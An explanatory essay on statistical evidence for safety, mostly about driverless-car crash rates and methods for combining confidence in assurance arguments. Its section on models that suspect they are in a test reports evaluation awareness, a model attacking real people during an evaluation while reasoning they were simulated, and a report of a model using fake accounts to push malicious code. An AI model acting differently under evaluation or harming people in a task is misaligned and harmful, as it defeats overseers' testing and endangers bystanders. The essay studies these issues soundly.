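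An upper limit is also different from a best guess. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. It gives the example of a sensor that misses none of 1,000 pedestrians, for which the average estimate of the miss rate is 1 in 1,002. The 3/p rule gives an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000 from the same data, so anyone making a safety claim has to specify which figure they are using.

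The rule works for distance too. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) consider a limit of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres. Three times that is about 11.5 million kilometres without a collision (they give 11.6 million). If there is one collision during the test, the manufacturer needs a distance at which a car exactly at the limit would have no more than one collision only 5 percent of the time. If $x$ is the number of collisions to expect at the limit, the condition is $e^{-x}(1+x) = 0.05$, which gives $x = 4.74$ instead of 3. Further collisions raise the requirement again:

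| Collisions during the test | Required distance, as a multiple of 1/p | Distance for a limit of one per 3.85 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 11.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.74 | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 6.30 | 24.2 million km |
| 3 | 7.75 | 29.9 million km |

A manufacturer can't choose the row after seeing the result. Suppose it plans to drive 11.5 million kilometres, has one collision, and extends the test to 18.3 million. A car exactly at the limit would pass at the first stage 5 percent of the time and at the second stage another 2.6 percent of the time, so the real confidence is about 92 percent. Further extensions would lower it again.

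The test can also reject cars that meet the limit. A car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22 percent chance of completing the 11.5 million kilometres without a collision, and a car with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 percent chance. In practice, a manufacturer needs either a system far better than the limit or a much longer test.

### Results that seemed to rule testing out

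Civil aviation has much stricter limits, with a common target of one failure that could bring down an airliner per billion flight hours. Under the 3/p rule, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of testing, or about 340,000 years on one computer. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could not establish failure rates this low. Running several separately written programs and choosing the output by majority vote didn't solve the problem, because showing that the programs fail independently would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

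Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer has no prior view of the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

If $t$ equals $t_0$, this is one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand, and very little reason to expect a billion.

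Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this kind of arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the American rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Showing that it is 20 percent safer would take about 5 billion miles, because the two rates are close. Automotive IQ's *How much testing will prove automated cars are safe?* reports this result as about 225 years of nonstop driving for 100 cars.

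Werling and colleagues use the term "approval trap" for trying to prove a finished car safe by field testing alone. BMW instead combined evidence about individual components, which requires far less driving but more assumptions.

### What driverless mileage has settled

The arithmetic is the same as in 2016, but driverless cars have now covered far more miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Its fleet now covers the 11.5 million kilometres from the example above in about two weeks.

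Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives some of the results, with several counts calculated from Waymo's rounded figures. The expected number of deaths is a rough estimate from the national rate. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives that rate as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024.

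| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Can the data settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | about 437 | about 80 | Yes, 82% fewer |
| Crash that injures a pedestrian | about 93 | 7 | Yes, 93% fewer |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | Yes, 95% fewer |
| Head-on crash with an airbag deployment | about 13 | 9 | No |
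| Death | about 3 | Not reported separately | No |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but the difference from the human figure of 58 is too large for chance to explain. The multiple for three failures is 7.75, so at the 95 percent upper limit Waymo would expect about 8 such crashes, still roughly 87 percent below the human figure. Waymo didn't need billions of miles to show this because serious injuries are much more common than deaths and the difference from human drivers is much bigger than 20 percent.

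Fatal crashes are so rare that it is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have fewer of them than human drivers. To show a death rate below the 2024 national rate, the 3/p rule requires 250 million miles without any deaths, or about 395 million with one. Waymo has passed the first figure, but it says it doesn't yet have enough mileage to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes. The national rate also includes motorways and country roads, so it is a poor benchmark for city taxis. Waymo's other evidence about deaths is indirect. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the car that started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other car.

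A percentage can also look more conclusive than it is. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as they are would have a 15 percent chance of having none. The same mileage is enough to show a difference in crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about 7 and human drivers would have had about 56.

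Two peer-reviewed papers by Waymo researchers use the same approach. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the first covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles, compared eleven crash types separately, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than for people driving recent models with modern safety features.

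Most of this work involves Waymo, so the independent study in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is important. It found 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. The difference varied by city, from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

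The Waymo record supports a strong claim about injury crashes, but most of the evidence came from carrying passengers on public roads, after Waymo had already decided to remove the driver. Waymo says that the crash data are not meant to establish what is safe enough, and that it makes that judgement in a safety case before releasing each version. Kalra and Paddock's result therefore remains a serious obstacle for a manufacturer that wants to show before launch, through test driving alone, that its cars will rarely kill anyone.

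### Test conditions that differ from use

A failure count supports a claim about future use only under certain assumptions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes the integrity of evidence, which confidence intervals can describe, from its validity, and the 3/p rule deals only with integrity.

It assumes, to begin with, that the test conditions match the conditions of use. Suppose a detector fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters under the conditions its manufacturer tested, but 1 percent of real encounters happen in conditions that the test left out, where it fails 10 percent of the time. Its overall failure rate is

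$$0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0011$$

That is about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the tested rate. Nearly all the failures come from the 1 percent of use that nobody tested. To be sure the overall rate is below 2 in 10,000, the manufacturer would have to know that the untested conditions make up no more than about 0.1 percent of use.

Engineers call such a change between test and use distribution shift. Scanlon and colleagues describe an analysis of a driverless fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where human drivers crash less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, it spent more time in dense districts, and the human crash rate for its mix of streets was more than 30 percent above the county average. A collision rate from the early period would have been a poor forecast for the later one even if the software had stayed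 the same.

Waymo partly deals with this by weighting the human crash rate according to where its cars drive. It can't do the same for time of day, because the available data on human mileage are annual averages. Weighting by location makes the comparison with people fairer but doesn't extend it to new places. The results cover surface streets in cities without appreciable snow, so they provide little evidence about how safe the cars would be on a snowy motorway. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

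One remedy is to describe how people will use the system and weight the tests accordingly. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, call this description the operational profile. They estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input wrong, using the profile and evidence about how well the classifier withstands small changes to its inputs. They use the profile because software reliability depends on what users do with the software, so the same network can be reliable for one customer but not for another.

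Weighting also lets engineers test hard cases more often than they occur. Automotive IQ describes a 2017 proposal from the University of Michigan's Mcity centre to break difficult driving situations into modules that engineers could test or simulate repeatedly. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in 1 percent of trips, a manufacturer could run thousands of such tests and give the result a weight of 1 percent. This saves a great deal of driving, but an error in the weight directly distorts the estimated failure rate.

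### Failures that come in groups

Using $(1-p)^n$ also means assuming that the trials are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 30,000 images in under 17 minutes, but if the detector misses a person in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. If all 30 frames in each second succeed or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials. It then supports a miss rate below 3 in 1,000, rather than below 1 in 10,000.

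Usually the frames are only partly related. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of trials in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With groups of 30 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 30,000 images are worth about 7,700 independent ones.

Fleets can have the same problem, since one software update can affect every car. Waymo's confidence intervals use a Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes happen independently. Its margin for injury crashes is wide enough to hold up even if many crashes are grouped, but a barely significant result might not hold up.

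### Systems that change during the test

A test result applies to the version that engineers tested. When a driverless car has a collision, its developers try to fix the cause, which changes the system. The kilometres driven before the change may provide little evidence about the new version, because retraining a network to remove one error can introduce others.

Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases, on the grounds that dividing the miles would leave too few for each analysis. The pooled figure can hide a bad release. Suppose the last 5 million of Waymo's 271.3 million miles used a version with the same rate of injury crashes as human drivers. That version would have had about 19 injury crashes instead of 3, but the overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would only fall from 82 to 81 percent. Examining that release separately would reveal the difference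 much sooner.

Larger fleets make it more practical to analyze each software release separately. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles through March, about 50 million more than three months earlier. Human drivers would have had about 10 serious-injury crashes over those 50 million miles, enough to check a release that stayed in use for the whole quarter. At the national rate, they would have caused only about 0.6 deaths. A developer that updates its software every few months may therefore never collect enough miles on one version to measure that version's fatality rate directly.

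### Failures that nobody records

Testers also have to recognise each failure. If labellers overlook 1 in 5 of the detector's misses at random, the manufacturer can correct for this by testing 25 percent more. A longer test doesn't help if labellers and the detector overlook the same people, such as those in dark clothing.

Crash statistics also have labelling problems. The IIHS researchers examined 736 public-road crashes of several companies' vehicles with automated driving engaged, and judged that only 22 percent were serious enough for a person to report to the police. Counting all 736 would have more than quadrupled the total. Human drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so an uncorrected comparison would make human drivers look safer than they are.

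Waymo corrects its human benchmark for injury crashes by assuming that 32 percent go unreported. It admits that this national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74 percent lower. The uncertainty about underreporting therefore changes the size of the benefit but doesn't remove it. A manufacturer could check each of its assumptions this way, by working out how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn the safety claim.

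### Adding what engineers already believe

The 3/p rule does not use anything an engineer knew before the test. Bayesian methods can include this knowledge, but they normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few engineers could honestly give. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer makes only a limited statement, and the method finds the least favourable prior probabilities consistent with it.

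Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a detector's miss rate is at most $\varepsilon$, a tenth of the limit $p$, and has no view about how the remaining 10 percent is spread. The least favourable possibility is that the favourable 90 percent sits exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the other 10 percent sits just above $p$, where the detector breaks the limit but is most likely to pass the test anyway. Writing $\theta$ for the initial 90 percent, the confidence that the rate is within the limit after $n$ trials without a miss is at least

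$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+(1-\theta)\,e^{-(p-\varepsilon)n}}$$

This method reaches 95 percent after about $0.83/p$ trials, instead of $3/p$. For the limit of one collision per 3.85 million kilometres, the required distance falls from 11.5 million to about 3.2 million kilometres. If the engineer were only 50 percent sure at the start, the method would require about $3.3/p$ trials, slightly more than the ordinary rule requires.

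The objection is that the conclusion depends mostly on the prior belief. In the example, 3.2 million kilometres of driving raise confidence only from 90 to 95 percent, and the claim is no better than the grounds for the initial 90 percent. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier Bayesian method, which some of them helped develop, did not specify where engineers should get this prior knowledge. They propose deriving it from the operational profile and robustness evidence. This makes the prior easier to inspect, but an error in the profile would affect both the prior and the test.

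A single miss during the test creates another difficulty, because it can reduce confidence in the claim to zero. The engineer's statement allows for a perfect detector, so the least favourable prior may put the whole 90 percent on perfection, which one miss rules out. To avoid this, the engineer must also state a miss rate that the detector could not plausibly beat. Such a limit should be easy to defend for a neural network on city streets.

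### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so measuring them could make tests shorter. Hydrologists use a branch of statistics called extreme value theory to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Engineers can apply the same method to cars by recording how closely the cars pass pedestrians, fitting a curve to the closest passes, and extending the curve to a distance of zero to estimate how often they would collide.

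A common choice is the generalised Pareto distribution. Among passes closer than 1 metre, the share that are closer by at least a further $y$ metres is

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ the shape of the tail. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres and passes within 1 metre of a pedestrian 1,000 times, including 10 times within half a metre. Three curves fit these two counts exactly:

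| Shape $\xi$ | Expected passes within 25 cm | Predicted contact with a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.01 | Never |
| 0 | 1 | Once in 10 million km |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | About once in 1 million km |

With the middle curve, a million kilometres would be enough to estimate a collision rate that would otherwise take tens of millions to measure. But the fleet has had too few very close passes to tell the curves apart. One pass within 25 centimetres would be unsurprising under either of the lower two curves, even though their predicted collision rates differ tenfold.

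More data on near misses would not help engineers estimate how often collisions happen if the two have different causes. Near misses can support an estimate of how often a car detects a pedestrian but leaves too little room and hits them. But a car that fails to detect someone in a reflective jacket may hit them at full speed without any earlier close passes, so engineers need separate evidence that this kind of collision is rare.

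### Models that suspect they are in a test

Unlike a pedestrian detector, a general-purpose AI model can suspect that it is being tested, which can break the assumption that test conditions match use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 percent of cases one pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

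Suppose evaluators run 10,000 independent trials and see no harmful behaviour. The 3/p rule puts the upper limit on its rate at 3 in 10,000. If the model suspected a test in 96 percent of the trials, only 400 show how it behaves without that suspicion. In the worst case, where the other 9,600 show nothing about ordinary use, the upper limit rises to 3 in 400, 25 times higher. Even this limit assumes the 400 trials are typical of real use, but they may be unusual tasks that happened not to look like tests.

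The worst case may be too pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) uses "evaluation invariance" for the extent to which a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is in a test. With perfect invariance, all 10,000 trials would count, but evaluators rarely know how close a model comes to this.

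Anthropic has published evidence about its model Claude Mythos 5.2. cheema reports that investigators examined the model's internal states in audit transcripts, and that a second model, acting as a judge, found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of them. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. These figures measure something narrower than AISI's 96 percent, which includes cases where the model merely considered the possibility of a test. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

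Bad behaviour in a test is harder to dismiss. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model tried to attack real people unrelated to its task during an AISI cybersecurity evaluation. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can still harm them. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

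A model's suspicion that it is being tested also makes it hard to tell whether a new model is an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. To separate these explanations, evaluators would have to compare a model's behaviour on similar tasks when it suspects a test and when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96 percent of the time, they have few cases without suspicion.

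## How doubts about model, data and specification combine

A manufacturer can be fairly sure that its test labels are accurate, that its images resemble real streets and that its definition of "pedestrian" is complete, yet be much less sure that all three are true.

Suppose the assurance argument needs twenty claims to be true, and the engineers are 99 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence that all twenty are true is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82 percent. If nobody knows how the claims are related, probability theory still gives limits, known as Fréchet bounds:

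$$1-\sum_i d_i \ \le\ \Pr(\text{all claims true})\ \le\ \min_i c_i$$

The confidence in claim $i$ is $c_i$, and the doubt about it is $d_i = 1-c_i$. Suppose there are twenty claims, each with 1 percent doubt. In the worst case, no two claims can be false together, so the doubts add up to 20 percent and the confidence that all twenty claims are true is 80 percent. In the best case, the claims are either all true or all false, and that confidence is 99 percent. This could happen if all twenty depended on the same inspector, whose work was either all sound or all worthless.

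If the engineers have 99 percent confidence in each of the twenty claims, assuming independence makes little difference. Confidence in the whole argument is 82 percent with that assumption and at least 80 percent without it. At 95 percent per claim, the assumption matters a great deal, because joint confidence is 36 percent with independence but could be as low as zero without it. To guarantee 95 percent for the whole argument without assuming independence, the engineers would need 99.75 percent confidence in each claim.

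### What follows when an assumption fails

The 82 percent is the probability that every claim in the argument is true, not the probability that the car is safe. If the labels turn out to be inaccurate, the manufacturer no longer knows the detector's miss rate, but the detector still finds the same people. A failed assumption removes support for the safety claim without showing that the system is unsafe.

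Writing $A$ for "all the assumptions hold", the probability of safety has two parts:

$$\Pr(\text{safe}) = \Pr(A)\Pr(\text{safe}\mid A) + \Pr(\text{not }A)\Pr(\text{safe}\mid \text{not }A)$$

If the twenty claims together guarantee safety, and the engineers think the car would have an even chance of being safe if any of them were false, the probability that it is safe is $0.82 + 0.18 \times 0.5$, or 91 percent. The engineers also need grounds for the even chance, and those grounds can be doubted in turn.

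In *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024) build an assurance argument around this formula. Their example is a function that recognises construction signs on a motorway, so that an automated car can hand control back to its driver. A "sufficiency claim" states that the function recognises every construction sign, assuming that the camera works properly and the weather stays within the specification. A "resilience claim" states that if either assumption fails, other measures detect the problem and switch the function off. Most assurance arguments focus on the sufficiency claim, but if an assumption is doubtful, evidence for the resilience claim may improve the overall result more than further testing in good weather.

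### How a little doubt swamps a strong claim

Doubt has its largest effect on very strong claims. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who will say only that a system's probability of failure on each use is below some value $y$, and who has a doubt $x$ about this. The expert doesn't say how bad the system might be if the claim is wrong. In the worst case that fits this statement, the failure probability is $y$ if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. The expected failure rate is then

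$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

For a claimed failure rate of one in ten million, held with 99 percent confidence, this expected rate comes to about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the 1 percent doubt. Strengthening the claim to one in a billion would barely change the result, because the expected rate can't fall below 1 percent while the doubt stays at 1 percent. To show an expected rate of 1 in 1,000, the expert could claim 1 in 10,000 with 99.91 percent confidence. Even a claim that the system never fails would need 99.9 percent confidence to show the same expected rate.

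The effect also appears in engineering judgements. Bloomfield and colleagues gave 12 experts a description of a nuclear safety system and asked how likely it was to fail, with more information at each stage and a group discussion at the end. Three experts distrusted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90 percent confident that it failed no more than 1 time in 100, which would put it in the second of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Yet their average failure probability was also about 1 in 100, on the boundary with the weakest level, because a small chance that the system is much worse than expected raises the average far more than a small chance that it is much better can lower it.

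Assessors often allow for this informally by giving a system a weaker rating than the evidence seems to support. At the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, doubts about the software development process led assessors to multiply the estimated failure probability of the reactor's main protection system by ten.

The formula's worst case is extreme, since a pedestrian detector that missed everybody would fail early tests. Strigini (2025) proposes adding "backup claims", which are weaker but better supported. Suppose a manufacturer is 99 percent confident in a rate of 1 in 10 million and, on other grounds, 99.99 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The worst-case expected rate is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times lower than without the backup claim. Backup material would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators like to see it anyway, and Strigini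 thinks they are right. Certainty is seldom available, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues call this "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*.

### Subjective logic and trust discounting

A single probability can't show how much evidence lies behind it. An engineer who has watched a detector find 500 of 1,000 pedestrians might put its chance of finding the next one at 50 percent, and so might an engineer who knows nothing about it. Subjective logic, a formalism that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, separates the two cases by describing an opinion with four numbers:

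- belief $b$, the support for the claim
- disbelief $d$, the support for its opposite
- uncertainty $u$, the part that the evidence leaves open
- base rate $a$, the probability someone would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5

Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1, and the expected probability is $b + au$. The engineer who saw the test has an opinion close to $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, while the other has $(0, 0, 1)$. Both have an expected probability of 0.5.

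To turn $r$ successes and $s$ failures into an opinion, an engineer calculates

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+W},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+W},\qquad u=\frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

The prior weight $W$, usually 2, determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. Every such opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters $r+aW$ and $s+(1-a)W$. With $a=0.5$ and $W=2$, this is the same Beta calculation engineers would do for a single test, so subjective logic makes a difference only when they combine several opinions.

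One way to combine them is trust discounting, which weakens an opinion according to how far people trust its source. If $t$ is the belief that the source is trustworthy, the discounted opinion is

$$b' = t\,b,\qquad d' = t\,d,\qquad u' = 1-t+t\,u$$

Distrust turns belief and disbelief into uncertainty, which is how people treat an unreliable witness. If a witness reports that the road was dry, and a listener then learns that the witness was asleep, the listener is left uncertain about the road but has no reason to conclude that it was wet.

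Herd and Burton use discounting to connect doubts about the model, the data and the specification. They treat a measurement of the model as the original report. Evidence about the data determines how far to trust that measurement, and evidence about the specification could in turn determine how far to trust the evidence about the data.

### The traffic-sign example

Herd and Burton's worked example uses the traffic-sign classifier from their experiment, which found 470 of the 480 construction signs in its test set, a detection rate of 98 percent. With $W=2$, the opinion is $b = 470/482 = 0.975$, $d = 10/482 = 0.021$ and $u = 2/482 = 0.004$. They suggest using the lower end of the 95 percent interval, which they give as 95.6 percent, as a cautious estimate.

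They then discount this opinion for calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. They measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's stated probability for each sign and the correct answer (0 or 1). Over the 480 construction signs, the squared differences add up to 2.148, so the disbelief in good calibration is $2.148/482$, or 0.004. After this discount, the published cautious estimate is 94 percent.

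The last step is data coverage, the share of the specified driving conditions that the test images include. Herd and Burton tried a range of values for coverage rather than measuring it for their data. The cautious estimate fell to 91 percent with 99 percent coverage and to 70 percent with 90 percent coverage.

Two of the published details are wrong. The paper gives the uncertainty of the calibration opinion as 0.0002, but its own formula gives $2/482$, or 0.004. (Dividing by all 12,629 test images instead of the 480 construction signs would produce roughly the printed figure.) With the correct value, the calibration opinion is $(0.991, 0.004, 0.004)$ and the discounted opinion is $(0.967, 0.021, 0.013)$. The intervals that the paper labels 95 percent are also really 99 percent intervals. The table shows the effect of correcting both:

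| What the estimate takes into account | Published cautious estimate | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Number of test signs | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Calibration as well | 94% | 94.3% |
| 99% coverage as well | 91% | about 92% |
| 90% coverage as well | 70% | about 77% |

Understating the uncertainty raised the published estimates and using wider intervals lowered them, so the two errors nearly cancel after the calibration step. Fraunhofer IKS's own summary of the work, *Machine Learning Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, gives 96 and then about 95 percent, which is consistent with using true 95 percent intervals and the understated uncertainty.

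The estimates fall so quickly because discounting has the same effect as throwing away evidence. After the calibration step, the opinion is equivalent to a test with about 152 signs found and 3 missed. With 90 percent coverage, it is equivalent to one with about 16 signs found and a third of a sign missed.

### What the discounted estimates mean

The 77 percent is a discounted estimate, not a lower limit on the share of signs the classifier will find on the road. Suppose the test images leave out 10 percent of the specified conditions, and the classifier misses every sign in those conditions. If they account for 10 percent of the signs on real roads and the classifier finds at least 96.2 percent of the others, it finds at least 86.6 percent overall, which is above the estimate. But if they account for half of all signs, the true rate could be as low as 48 percent.

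The result can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on how often the missing conditions occur, and the coverage figure doesn't include that frequency. Herd and Burton describe their distributions as quantifying "subjective trust", and say that further empirical work has to show how well the distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty.

The calibration step is also debatable. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can cause signs to be misclassified and so bias the detection rate. But the count of 470 out of 480 comes from comparing the classifier's answers with the labels, so the 10 misses already include any sign it misclassified. Doubts about the labels would be a better reason to discount that figure.

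Trust discounting can't represent a known bias either. If a manufacturer knows that the miss rate on its roads is twice the rate in the test, it should raise its estimate from about 2 percent to about 4 percent. But discounting multiplies belief and disbelief by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 47 to 1 however large the discount. The interval widens, and the average moves towards the base rate by an amount unrelated to the bias.

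The choice of priors also matters. Raising $W$ from 2 to 10 lowers the cautious estimate for the 480 signs from 96.2 to about 95.2 percent, a tolerable change. The base rate can distort the result more. In the example from Herd and colleagues, the classifier finds 500 of 510 signs, the assumptions are "very likely true with high confidence" (an expected probability of 91 percent), and the engineers know nothing about what happens if the assumptions fail. The published expected probability for the top claim is 98 percent, but the formula for total probability gives only 94 percent if the claim is assigned a probability of one half when the assumptions fail.

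The difference comes from subjective logic's deduction rule, which calculates a new base rate for the conclusion from the other opinions. Here the new base rate is about 0.98, as if the function worked equally well with a broken camera and a working one. With a base rate of 0.5, the lower bound would be about 80 percent instead of the published 89.6 percent. An engineer who looked only at the inputs, where complete ignorance appears as $(0, 0, 1)$, would probably not notice this.

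Such choices can decide whether a system passes. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti) describes a case from Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) in which the target was 98 percent and the measured result was 99.5 percent. After the adjustment for uncertainty, the expected value of 98.76 percent still met the target, but the lower bound did not. If the whole adjustment came from uncertainty with a base rate of 0.5, about 1.5 percent of the opinion was uncertain. With the same uncertainty and a base rate of 0.9, the expected value would be 99.4 percent.

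The problem remains in later work. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to updating confidence during operation, but leave doubts about the priors out of scope. They use their judgement to add uncertainty to the measured result to allow for doubts about the quality of their dataset.

The method is still useful for comparing sources of doubt. In the traffic-sign example, a modest gap in coverage weakens the safety claim much more than the small test set does, so a manufacturer would do better to collect images of the missing conditions than more images of the usual ones. That conclusion holds for both the published and the recalculated figures. Subjective logic also has rules for evidence that strengthens a claim, such as a robustness test that supports a measured detection rate, and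 Herd and Burton plan to study these next.

### Other ways to calculate confidence

Subjective logic grew partly out of Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets evidence support a set of possibilities without dividing the support among them. A blurred image might provide support of 0.6 for "pedestrian", 0.3 for "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.1 for "anything at all". The belief that the object is a pedestrian is 0.6, while the plausibility is 1 because all the evidence is consistent with a pedestrian.

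The theory has a standard rule for combining independent sources, which discards contradictory combinations and scales up the rest. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed that the result can be absurd. Suppose one sensor gives 99 percent to "pedestrian" and 1 percent to "road sign", while another gives 99 percent to "cyclist" and 1 percent to "road sign". The road sign is the only option both sensors support, so the rule gives it 100 percent. According to Herd and Burton, Jøsang defends the rule by arguing that it is meant for combining constraints and that people have applied it to the wrong situations. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, and an engineer has to choose a rule before calculating anything.

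Baconian methods avoid probabilities. Goodenough and colleagues list the reasons to doubt a claim, which they call defeaters, and count how many the engineers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three of five, the confidence is 3/5. Herd and Burton stress that this doesn't mean 60 percent, so engineers can't combine it with a measured failure rate. The score also depends on how the engineers divide up the doubts. If they split one of the eliminated doubts into three, the score would rise to 5/7 without new evidence.

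Of these methods, Bayesian networks best represent doubts that have a common source. A network consists of a diagram, in which arrows show how variables depend on one another, and tables of conditional probabilities. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example from software testing. Testers need an oracle, a procedure that decides whether each output is correct. The developers derive both the software and the oracle from the specification, so a mistake in the specification can cause errors in both.

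With the example's figures, incorrect software passes its tests 33 percent of the time, and a pass raises confidence in the software only from 98.5 to 99.5 percent. If the developers first check that the specification is suitable for testing, and go ahead only if it is, incorrect software passes 13 percent of the time. The most effective improvement in this model is therefore a better specification rather than more tests. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that the probabilities were "plucked from the air", and recommend such networks mainly for exploring how different numbers would change the results.

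*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) applies a network to a learned system, with variables for data appropriateness, model robustness and test coverage. Part of the network's structure comes from a fault tree, a diagram of how individual faults combine into a failure. Somebody still has to supply the dependencies, because an assurance argument shows which claims support which others, but not whether the same mistake could undermine two of them.

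### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In 2017 Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, published a critique of 12 methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway changed some of the inputs in the inventors' published examples and got implausible results from all 12 methods. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of these cases.

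Some methods of combining confidence in subclaims, such as averaging, can hide a serious weakness. For example, the claim that a car is safe might rest on twenty subclaims. If confidence is 99 percent in nineteen of them but 5 percent in the other, that the brakes work in the rain, the average is still 94 percent.

The results can also depend on how an engineer divides the argument into subclaims. Two subclaims with 95 and 50 percent confidence average 72.5 percent. If the engineer replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent.

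In another case, a Bayesian network calculated confidence in the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. With 85 percent confidence that the list was complete, the network gave 89.46 percent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list's completeness to 0.01 percent, the result fell only to 86.4 percent. With this network, engineers could be almost certain that they had missed a hazard and still be highly confident that the system was safe.

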